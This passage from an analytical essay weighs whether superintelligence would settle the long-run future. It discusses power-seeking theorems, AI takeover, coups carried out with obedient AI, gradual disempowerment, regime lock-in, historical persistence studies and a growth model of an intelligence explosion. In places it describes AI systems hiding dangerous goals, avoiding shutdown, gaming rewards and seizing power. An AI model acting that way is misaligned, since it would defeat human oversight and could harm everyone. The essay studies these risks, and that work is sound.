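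One defence of that premise is that training often goes wrong. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and then started collecting the keys. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that language models understand much better what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he admits is far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused, for the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model loses nothing by refusing in a hypothetical conversation, and Thorstad himself mentions the worry that a system with dangerous goals would have an incentive to hide them.

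The other defence is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In it, an agent can enter a large room, enter a smaller one, or shut itself down permanently. Nobody knows what the agent values, so the theorem covers every way of shuffling its values among the possible states. In a precise sense, most of these shuffles make the large room a better choice than the small one, and either room a better choice than shutdown, because the large room offers the most states to choose from and shutdown offers only one. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

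Thorstad points out that an agent could avoid shutdown because it wanted to keep saving the whales, so the theorem doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will go there. So either designers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do. Training also doesn't produce values at random. It isn't just luck that a decent person prefers to help an old lady cross the street, even though there are many more ways to harm her.

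These are good objections to the theorem. They don't settle what goals training produces, and Thorstad doesn't claim that every possible defence fails.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism and defends part of the idea. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. On three of the four definitions he tries, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the more powerful option when the definition can rank the two options, but often it can't. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two buttons. The first button lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, while the other nine share the rest equally. An agent that hates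 one outcome and likes all the others will press the first button, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it at most a 92% chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will press the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. We therefore need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which button it will press.

Absolute power is different because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be at least as well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they were, as it would be in any other situation. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. His results therefore predict most about AI systems with a good chance of controlling the world, and little about systems in a world of many competing powers. He assumes that the agents maximise expected utility and doesn't claim that real AI systems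 will have anything like random goals.

The case for AI takeover depends heavily on how concentrated power is when superintelligence arrives. If developers build many AI systems, one that is both ruthless and successful is enough for a takeover, unless the others stop it.

### Seizure of power by people

People might also take over, using AI systems that do exactly as they're told. Alignment makes this route easier, because an army of perfectly obedient machines will serve whoever commands it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists human takeover as a separate danger from AI takeover, and argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment because aligned superintelligence would solve our other problems.

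Every coup so far has needed a lot of human help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. If AI systems do those jobs, the plotters only need to control the AI. A head of government might have legal command of an automated army and order it to ignore the courts. The managers of an AI company might have superintelligence months before anyone else. Someone might secretly train systems to be loyal to one person before the army buys them.

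People plotting a coup with AI would have to trust the AI systems to seize power for them, and would have to get rid of people who might have kept those systems in check. If the systems were secretly misaligned, the coup could turn into an AI takeover.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI. They want institutions to act before an intelligence explosion begins, because human decision-making would not speed up along with technology. If the last century's history had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Ordinary checks on power would not speed up either, so a four-year term of office would span about forty years' worth of technological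 change.

A country could also come to dominate the others without a coup. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that an intelligence explosion would leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, because even a small lead could become decisive. If two countries' capabilities each double every year, the one that is a year ahead stays twice as capable. But if the doublings keep getting faster, the same one-year lead might eventually be worth ten doublings, which is a thousandfold advantage. Rivals could prevent this by stealing the technology, joining forces, or attacking while they still had a chance, and slower progress would help them.

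Winning wouldn't settle the future immediately. MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator might later give up power or think hard about what to value. He considers both less likely than in an open society, because dictators usually want to keep their position and never have to hear opposing views. A democratic country that dominated the world would still have internal debate, but it would no longer face pressure from foreign competition.

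### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because these systems depend on people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers account for around 70% of spending, so companies have to employ people and make things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and willing officials. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or striking, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence may matter more. It's easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

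Ordinary competition could end the dependence of companies and states on people. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one whose AI makes better decisions faster. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to do, which gives employers even more reason to use AI. Workers earn and spend less, and more of the economy serves other AI systems. Countries that rely on human soldiers and administrators fall behind those that don't. All this could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

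Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the state just when the state has stopped depending on them. They compare it with rentier states, which live mainly on oil or other external income and have less need to listen to their citizens. The comparison has limits. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, although it still taxes its citizens and needs them to work.

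Culture might not protect people either. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems did most of the spreading and maintaining of ideas, an ideology could survive no matter how much it harmed humans.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might not manage to notice and stop a gradual loss of human influence, because companies that gained from automation would use their wealth to sway politics and public opinion. They suggest measuring how much influence humans still have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control and finding ways to align whole societies, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and similar scenarios for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted.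 If AI stalled while governments still needed human workers and soldiers, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

Kulveit and his co-authors call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible", and it could end in extinction if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. But like a takeover by misaligned AI, this loss would settle much less about what came afterwards, particularly because they think AI could make culture change faster.

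### Rulers who don't die and successors made to order

Any human regime has to survive the deaths of its leaders, and new generations never quite share the values of the old. Advanced technology could remove both difficulties. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect, but it would not let a leader copy himself.

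Rulers willing to die could choose successors who agreed with them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, so their makers will choose what those systems want. Parents may eventually be able to choose what their children want, too. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens who had been designed to love the regime.

The long-run future could also be settled without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought science often advances because old scientists die and younger ones accept the new theory. If moral progress works that way too, well-meaning parents and companies could stop it by giving every new mind the respectable opinions of the day. They might avoid this by leaving new minds free to form their own views, or by disagreeing enough among themselves about which views to pass on.

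MacAskill also worries that people will edit their own minds. A religious zealot might choose to become permanently certain that the faith was true, whatever the evidence. A politician might make their party loyalty irrevocable to prove it was sincere. Other people might then face pressure to do the same, for example by making themselves incapable of sympathy for views that their community hated. Some changes would leave people unwilling to reverse them. A person who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would be unlikely ever to undo it.

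People change their values over their lives, but someone who could edit their own mind might choose to keep their values fixed. This partly answers Hanson's point that immortality doesn't make values stable. The edit would have to work as intended, and it would matter to the long-run future only if such people also kept power.

### Whether one power has to win everywhere

Hanson's main objection, made on Overcoming Bias, is that MacAskill mixes up two ways in which values might stop changing. One power could take over the world and impose its values forever, or many powers could compete until the values best suited to competition became the most common. Immortality doesn't bring about a takeover, because immortals can compete with each other. Biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete. So lock-in by takeover needs a power that keeps its values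 stable and also wins everywhere. The only scenario Hanson thinks comes close is Bostrom's, in which a single AI system quickly outgrows everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen.

MacAskill argues in a later essay that the future could be settled without an overall winner. One country could set up an AGI-enforced constitution within its own borders and keep a stable share of world power. Two countries could agree a treaty and design all their military and police AI to enforce it, which would let them avoid war without having to trust each other's politicians. But they would need to inspect each other's AI systems well enough to know that no secret disloyal army existed, and nobody can do that yet.

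Space settlement could lock in a division of power on a much larger scale. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first can keep it indefinitely, so the first division of the stars would largely determine who has power from then on. A first come, first served rule would favor whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, while a government auction would favor whoever is richest. The race could start soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light.

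All this depends on defence keeping its advantage until technological maturity, but castles and trenches protected people only until someone invented a way past them. The opposite assumption doesn't help Hanson's case much, though. If attack beats defence, the strongest power may conquer everyone, which is the takeover he considers unlikely. The future would stay open if different powers kept taking the lead in a long contest, or if change continued inside each territory, which strong borders do nothing to prevent.

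That contest could be between AI systems as well as between people. The systems could trade, copy each other's ideas and compete for resources. The culture that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes would evolve faster than any human one. Competition might eventually favour the same values no matter who started with an advantage. If so, superintelligence wouldn't have determined the direction of the long-run future.

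MacAskill wants to stop competition from settling the long-run future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he proposed a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people would work out what is good before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to limit competition for centuries could easily freeze values itself, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this danger. MacAskill does acknowledge a "lock-in paradox" in the book, which is that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Still, Hanson has identified another route, in which a government could end up settling the future while trying to keep it open.

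### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity makes permanent rule look easier to achieve, because a regime wouldn't have to plan for a million years at the start. It could use each period of secure rule to secure a longer one. He doesn't say how likely the regime would be to fail at each stage, though this greatly affects its chance of lasting.

Suppose the first stage lasts 10 years and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before. Twenty stages take about 10 million years. If the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, its chance of surviving all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of surviving forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%.

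| Risk of losing power in each stage | Chance of lasting about 10 million years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 12% | 0 |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the stage) | 69% | 0 |
| Halves each time, but never falls below 1% | 70% | 0 |
| Halves each time | 81% | 81% |

A regime can last forever only if the risks of all the stages add up to a finite total. In the second row, the risk keeps falling towards zero, but too slowly, so the regime is certain to lose power eventually. This rules out a claim that the regime will last forever, but hardly affects a claim that it will last millions of years.

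The task is harder than the table makes it look. Each stage is twice as long as the last, so keeping the risk at 10% per stage means halving the risk per year every time. The yearly risk starts at about 1 in 100 and would have to fall to about 1 in 50 million by the twentieth stage and about 1 in 27 trillion in the bottom row. Only a regime that had eliminated nearly every source of change, including those nobody had thought of, could keep the risk that low.

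In the bottom row, more than half of the total risk comes in the first ten years and nearly four fifths in the first thirty, so opponents would have their best chance early. This fits MacAskill's view that the point of no return could come well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule. He thinks a regime may already be able to reach escape velocity, because AGI could arrive before the regime lost power.

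### Why someone would try

Rulers have long tried to entrench themselves and their beliefs. MacAskill gives the example of Mary I of England, who had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. The example supports his claim that people will try to entrench their beliefs, but it also shows how such attempts used to fail when a ruler died and the successor disagreed.

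An intelligence explosion would add new reasons to expect governments to keep power. If ordinary people could make biological weapons, governments would have a good argument for watching everyone, and that surveillance would also protect those governments from their opponents. Superintelligent advisers could tell rulers how to stay in power.

Some rulers might also think they had a duty to stay in power. MacAskill points out that a democrat who refused to lock anything in would be accepting some risk that fascists would rule later, and a fascist could reason the same way about democrats. People would therefore have a motive to try to lock in their rule, and their rivals would have the same motive to stop them. If the rivals were about equally strong, they might settle for sharing power.

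Another argument for expecting lock-in doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the world enters a state it will never leave, the chance that this happens within 10,000 years is about 63%, and within 100,000 years it is almost certain. Any fixed yearly chance, however small, also makes it almost certain given enough time. Critics expect history to stay in flux because it always has been, but MacAskill compares it to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always ends up in one slot.

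The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a stable regime would never fall. If each stable regime lasted a million years on average and then fell, the world would spend about 99% of its time under one stable regime or another. But these regimes might have quite different values, and the first would not have settled the long-run future any more than the later ones.

The argument also doesn't show when lock-in would happen. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the chance of lock-in in the coming century is only 1%, the same as for any later century that began with the future still open. Superintelligence would be special only if it raised the yearly chance sharply. MacAskill thinks it would, because death, disobedient soldiers, unpredictable successors and disruptive inventions could all cease to limit rulers within a few decades. If the yearly chance rose to 1 in 100, the chance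 of lock-in within a century would be 63%.

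## What history shows about lasting influence and earlier turning points

People have lived under governments for about 5,000 years, and many rulers wanted what they built to last forever, but none of it has stayed unchanged. That counts against the idea that anyone could determine the far future, unless superintelligence makes the past a bad guide. To be the most consequential event in history, superintelligence would also have to matter more than every earlier turning point.

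### How much earlier transitions changed

If consequence means how much people's lives change, the Industrial Revolution is the strongest rival to superintelligence. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser used whatever long-run estimates he could find to track human well-being from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. Life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until about 1800. By 2000 it was some 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. In a series by the economist Brad DeLong, world income per person stayed between about 90 and 200 dollars a year (at 1990 prices) from ancient times to 1800. By 2000 it was 6,539 dollars, about 33 times the top of that range. Energy use, military power and the share of people living in democracies all began rising sharply at around the same time. Muehlhauser found nothing remotely similar elsewhere in recorded history.

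Most of the gains came late. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain to between 1760 and 1830, yet DeLong's figure for 1850 is only 300 dollars. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025) puts the global average at 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023. Someone measuring world averages in 1850 could easily have underestimated the importance of the steam engine.

Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused these changes, and admits that this is "quite plausibly wrong". The early numbers are also reconstructions. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025), a newer series going back to the year 1, extends the World Bank's figure for 1990 backwards using growth rates from two older datasets. It rounds everything before 1990 because the underlying data are so uncertain. A 33-fold rise would still be clear despite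 large errors in the early figures, but smaller changes before 1800 might not show up.

In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris (2022) thinks prosperity changed a great deal before 1800. He measures it by energy use, since people need some 2,000 kilocalories a day to stay alive and can use any surplus for whatever they value. The geoscientist Earl Cook estimated in 1971 that North Americans were using about 230,000 kilocalories per person a day. Morris collected his own data for the last 16,000 years and got results close to Cook's. Growth sped up after plough farming began in the Middle East around 6000 BCE, and again after the first governments formed there around 3000 BCE. Energy use also fell for centuries at a time. After the Roman peak, no society captured as much energy per person until Song dynasty China, around 1100 CE.

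Morris thinks the past looks flat on charts because a scale tall enough to fit the year 2000 hides every earlier change. He cites the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's estimates of the energy that flows through each gram of a society. That flow rose seven- or eightfold between the earliest human societies and the Roman and Han Chinese empires, and about sevenfold between those empires and today's industrial economies. The two increases are proportionally similar, but the first took many thousands of years, while much of the second took two hundred. The Industrial Revolution therefore stands out for its speed at least as much as for its size.

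Agriculture is the other strong candidate. Muehlhauser calls it perhaps the best contender, but he leaves it out because it began before written records. It changed where people lived, what they did all day and who ruled them, but it did much less for their health. Morris reports that skeletons from around 1500 CE show diets and health typically no better than in 4000 BCE, although he thinks people's houses and possessions had roughly tripled in value.

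Nuclear weapons have so far had no comparable effect on these curves, and neither have past catastrophes. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population and the Second World War about 2.9%, and the long-run trends resumed after each. He would start to worry seriously about a lasting reversal if an event killed 15% or more. No event in recorded history has killed that large a share, though a large nuclear war might.

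The long nuclear peace is weak evidence that the danger was small. The researcher Anders Sandberg makes this point in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Seventy years without nuclear war might mean that the safeguards are good or that we have been lucky. It is hard to tell which, because if a nuclear war had wiped us out, we wouldn't be around to study the question.

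Some historians doubt that the Industrial Revolution was a single event. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, discusses colleagues who regard it as "a concept too many", though he finds it a useful abstraction. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* describes the view, now common among economic historians, that new techniques trickled into a few small sectors of the British economy. Crawford (2022) sees steam and coal as part of wider trends that began earlier and continued for longer. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the revolution looks almost perfectly on trend in a rough plot of the size of the world economy against its doubling time, although AI Impacts has no settled view.

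These doubts affect the comparison with superintelligence, because both events should be defined equally broadly. A single superintelligent machine should be compared with a single steam engine. If two and a half centuries of industrialisation count as one event, then so should the development of AI from the first computers to whatever follows superintelligence.

### Causing an outcome and settling it

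Nobody could build superintelligence without agriculture, writing and the Industrial Revolution. If an event's consequences included those of everything it made possible, these earlier developments would always rank above superintelligence. Judging an event only by how much it reduces uncertainty about the long-run future avoids this problem, and also changes how the earlier developments rank against one another.

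Suppose that in 1780 the hyper-informed observer gave liberal constitutional values a 2% chance of governing the far future. Ratification of the American constitution raises this to 3%, an American lead in AI raises it to 40%, and a world order enforced by AGI raises it to 95%. If those values could never have prevailed without the constitution, then in one sense the constitution caused the entire outcome. But ratification settled very little, because it left a 97% chance that something else would prevail. It raised the probability by 1 percentage point, compared with 55 for the world order enforced by AGI.

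By this measure, agriculture ranks surprisingly low. People began farming independently in several parts of the world, so the observer would have expected somebody to start sooner or later. Agriculture's invention caused most of what followed, but it mainly determined who farmed first. Writing also has several independent origins, so there was probably little doubt that humans would develop it.

World religions may have settled more about the future. If Muhammad had died as a child, it is hard to believe that someone else would have founded Islam. The major religions have lasted longer than almost any state, and Morris estimates that religious communities grew more than thirtyfold between 1000 BCE and 1350 CE. But their followers have changed what they believe and have often fought over it. Mary I and Elizabeth I were both Christians, and each had other Christians killed over what Christianity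 required. The founding of Christianity did much to determine which books they argued over, but had much less influence on which side won.

Destruction can be easier to make permanent. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill describes Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars between 1209 and 1229. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, and nobody has needed to suppress it since. But a purge can rule out one possible future without determining which of the others happens, so even a very durable purge may do little to settle the long-run future.

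It is less clear how much the Industrial Revolution determined what came later. Muehlhauser notes that Heron built a working steam engine in antiquity and that Archimedes practised something like modern science, yet neither led to industrialisation. Historians agree that several causes had to coincide but disagree about which ones. Industrialisation may have been a lucky accident, or the causes may have been bound to coincide somewhere eventually, leaving open only which countries would industrialise first.

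Where industry would start may have been settled long before the Industrial Revolution. *Developing Scales of Development* (Currie, 2014), a review of Morris's work, contrasts two families of theories about Western dominance. "Long-term lock-in" theories trace it to geographic, cultural or even genetic advantages that Western societies had from the beginning. The others stress recent events that let the West overtake its competitors. If the lock-in theories are right, an observer could have predicted thousands of years in advance where industry would start, and the Industrial Revolution settled little. If the others are right, the Industrial Revolution may have helped decide who will build superintelligence.

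Nuclear weapons mostly did the opposite of settling anything. They added a way for civilisation to end and left open whether it would.

The same test applies to superintelligence. If someone was always going to build it, the fact that it arrives settles no more than the arrival of farming did. But its arrival could settle which people or AI systems have power afterwards and what they value. That makes it a strong candidate for the most consequential event in history only if different builders would lead to lastingly different futures, and only if those questions were still open when they started.

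### How far back present differences go

Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of past events last. Melissa Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied a system of forced labour that Spain imposed in Peru and Bolivia. From 1573 to 1812, more than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts on either side of the system's boundary in Peru, where conditions had otherwise been similar. Households inside it now consume about 25% less, and stunted growth is about six percentage points more common among their children. She traces the difference partly to land ownership and to public goods such as road connections, which are still worse in the districts that supplied the miners.

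Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) went back further in *Persecution Perpetuated*, to the Black Death, when people in many German towns blamed the Jews for the plague and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in these towns as in towns that had Jewish communities but no medieval massacres. Support for the Nazi Party in 1928 was also higher in the towns with massacres. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that contact with outsiders weakens old attitudes.

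*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Morgan Kelly, 2019) cast doubt on much of this research. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so standard tests can make a coincidence look like overwhelming evidence. For example, if 200 districts fall into ten clusters of near-identical neighbours, the sample is closer to ten than to 200. Kelly showed the problem using artificial maps of random noise, in which nearby points had similar values. He then replaced the historical variable with such noise in more than two dozen persistence studies from leading journals. In most of them, the noise commonly explained the modern outcome better than the history did.

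Kelly's criticism means that very high statistical significance, which is common in this literature, is a poor reason to believe a particular result, though it doesn't show that the past has no lasting effects. Dell's comparison of near neighbours partly solves the problem, because places just across a boundary from each other are likely to share the same climate and terrain, but it doesn't make every household an independent piece of evidence.

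Even if all the findings are correct, they describe effects that lasted for centuries, and a claim about the far future needs effects that barely decay. If an effect loses half its strength every 500 years, less than a thousandth of it is left after 5,000. The effects were also unplanned, and it is much easier to have a long influence than to choose what it will be. Spain wanted silver, and presumably no official in 1573 was concerned with the height of Peruvian children in the twenty-first century.

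### How long constitutions and states last

Deliberate attempts to bind the future have a worse record. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) put the life expectancy of a national constitution since 1789 at about 19 years. Empires last longer, about 220 years on average according to *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Samuel Arbesman, 2011), which also found that an old empire was about as likely to collapse in the next year as a young one.

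In *The Vulnerability of Aging States*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity requires this risk to keep falling. These states could have used each secure century to prepare for the next, but they apparently got no safer.

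Averages can hide exceptions, and a single exception may be enough for lock-in. The American constitution has been in force since 1789. If every constitution faced the same constant risk of ending and lasted 19 years on average, the chance of one surviving for 237 years would be about 1 in 260,000. Countries have written far fewer constitutions than that, so the American one probably faces a much lower risk than most, whether because of its design, the country's wealth or the oceans on either side of the country.

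MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have steered the far future by writing the US Constitution, if AI systems one day enforce its liberal ideas. He says those ideas have already survived in a "modified but recognisable form" and gained power for some 250 years.

The original US Constitution protected slavery and left most women without a vote. Americans have since amended it to change both, which some of the founders would have opposed. The founders were arguably most successful at preserving a procedure for change, which is very different from locking in their own values. Preserving that procedure could still count as persistent path-dependence if it predictably makes the future better or worse.

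Morris's theory of values gives a deeper reason to doubt that founders' values survive technological change. Human Journey's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* summarises his view that how a society captures energy limits how people can organise it. On this theory, some values, such as fairness, appear everywhere in some form, but others depend on the stage of development, and people come to accept whichever ones suit it. Farming, for example, led people to tolerate much more hierarchy. If Morris is right, liberal values may have spread partly because they suited industrial economies, and an economy run by AI might favour different values. The founders' influence would then last only if someone locked it in before people's values changed.

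### Why attempts at permanence failed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in*, also from Forethought, lists four things that have ended regimes: foreign intervention, death, new technology and rebellion. It argues that AGI could weaken all of them, so past instability is not strong evidence that stability will remain impossible.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious reason past regimes failed to last. The Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and the Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also disrupt a regime without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but a visit from an American fleet in 1853 gave its government a reason to rearm. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in a 2008 chapter that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could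 see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

AGI would not by itself end the threat of foreign conquest. That would require one power to dominate the world, or rival powers to become permanently unable to conquer each other. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a world government hasn't been technically possible for long, so its absence in the past is weak evidence about the future. That is fair, but it means this part of the argument depends on politics rather than on what AI can do.

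Death looks easier to eliminate. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. New leaders had new ideas, and the system obeyed them as it had obeyed the old ones. According to Wiblin and Harris's introduction to the interview, Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

Sandberg disagrees. Using data on authoritarian leaders, he modelled how their risk of losing power changes with age, then estimated what would happen if they didn't age. In the model, their average time in power rose by only four years, from around 12. New dictators are at great risk because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of their competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because they are getting old. Relatively few die at home in bed, and most lose power to the ambitious people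 around them.

Caplan and Sandberg can both be right, because they are discussing different regimes. Sandberg's average includes many weak dictators whom a rival general would have removed at any age. Caplan is writing about totalitarian states, where the leader already has the generals under control. Of the seven main Soviet leaders, five died in office. *Alternation through Death* points out that Andropov and Chernenko, who took over at 68 and 73, both ruled briefly and peacefully until they died of natural causes. Gorbachev took over at 54 and lost power after an attempted coup, as the country broke apart.

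The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. He is investigating whether medicine is keeping dictators alive longer or they have become better at holding on to power. Either way, old age probably threatens dictators more now than it did in the 1950s, so ending aging would help them more.

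Another problem is that Sandberg had no data on ageless dictators. If one dictator in fifty would rule for a thousand years without aging, that alone would add about 20 years to the average, and that dictator would matter far more to the long-run future than the other 49. But nobody could have identified such dictators in the data, because they would all have died within a normal lifespan.

Some difficulties of succession would also remain even if rulers didn't die, and a ruler's death doesn't guarantee change that anyone wants. *Forever Leaders* observes that monarchies sometimes survived for generations even though every king died. A new king might govern differently, but his subjects were not necessarily any freer.

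The third cause, new technology, changes who has power and which ideas spread. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop causing such changes at technological maturity, but before then superintelligence would make the disruption much worse. A regime hoping for permanence would first have to survive what might be the fastest burst of invention in history. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime could survive it if it already dominated the world and had plenty of loyal AI systems, since no invention would help a powerless group enough to let it win. Their argument is convincing only for a regime that is dominant before the burst begins or soon after.

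AI would make the clearest difference to rebellion, because machines that reliably obeyed the ruler would never side with the rebels. Sandberg found that rivals remove more dictators than old age does, but obedient machines would stop many of those rivals.

The causes of losing power have to be removed together, as a rough calculation shows. Dictators who last 12 years on average have about an 8% chance of losing power each year. Sandberg's extra four years would lower this to about 6%, so ageing accounts for roughly a quarter of the risk. A simple model would have four causes, each contributing 2 percentage points to a constant annual risk.

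| Causes removed | Yearly risk of losing power | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12.5 years |
| One | 6% | 17 years |
| Two | 4% | 25 years |
| Three | 2% | 50 years |
| All four | 0% | No limit |

Removing the first cause, old age, adds about four years, much as Sandberg found. Removing the third adds 25 years, and removing the fourth has a far larger effect. So the small effect of curing old age is a poor guide to what would happen if AI removed the other causes as well.

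By the same arithmetic, a regime that had eliminated three of the causes would still last only 50 years on average. To last a million years on average, it would have to cut its total yearly risk to one in a million, including the risk from causes that nobody has listed. Finnveden and his co-authors say that their list is not exhaustive. It omits, for instance, mistakes by the ruler's own advisers and flaws that every loyal machine shares.

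A few historical cases partly test whether rulers can prevent change. Japan shut out most foreign influence for over two centuries, but the regime that did so fell within 15 years of the American fleet's arrival. Hereditary monarchies had a workable way to settle succession but still lost wars and faced revolutions. In both cases, rulers had dealt with one cause of change and remained exposed to others. No ruler has ever had an army that couldn't disobey, advisers that never aged and no foreign rivals, because no society has yet had AGI. Historians therefore have no precedent for estimating how likely such a regime would be to fall in any given year.

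## Economic models of how fast and how far superintelligence would change the world

Economists have tried to model how fast AI could improve once it does some of the research that improves AI. In their models, the improvements either speed up or peter out. Each improvement could be harder to find than the one before, so Good may have been wrong to write that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

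### The feedback model

AI capability, A, is roughly how much useful work AI can do with a fixed amount of computing. In a standard model of innovation, the growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ × A^−β, where L is the amount of research effort.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it's lower, extra researchers help less, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress half as fast once A has quadrupled.

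As long as people do the research, L grows slowly. Suppose AI takes over all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so the outcome depends on whether λ or β is larger.

If λ−β is 0.2, A's growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, each time A doubles, so each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into less than eight times the length of the first, because 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … adds up to about 7.7. If λ−β is −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so A keeps growing, but its growth rate keeps falling. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

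| λ−β | Length of each doubling | Time to a 1,000-fold rise | Time to a million-fold rise | Time to unbounded capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% of the last | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | Same as the last | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| −0.2 | 115% of the last | 20 years | 101 years | Never |

The sign of λ−β matters less than the last column suggests. A million-fold rise takes about 18 years when λ−β is 0.02 and about 23 years when it is −0.02. Only the first curve reaches infinity, but people would have trouble telling which curve they were on for the first two decades.

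No real quantity becomes infinite. The model keeps λ and β constant forever and assumes that AI can do every research task. It leaves out limits on chips, electricity, data and the time that experiments take, as well as limits on how much software can improve. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. So a positive λ−β predicts a burst of progress that lasts until one of these limits stops it, but the model doesn't predict when that would happen.

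### Estimates of a fast transition

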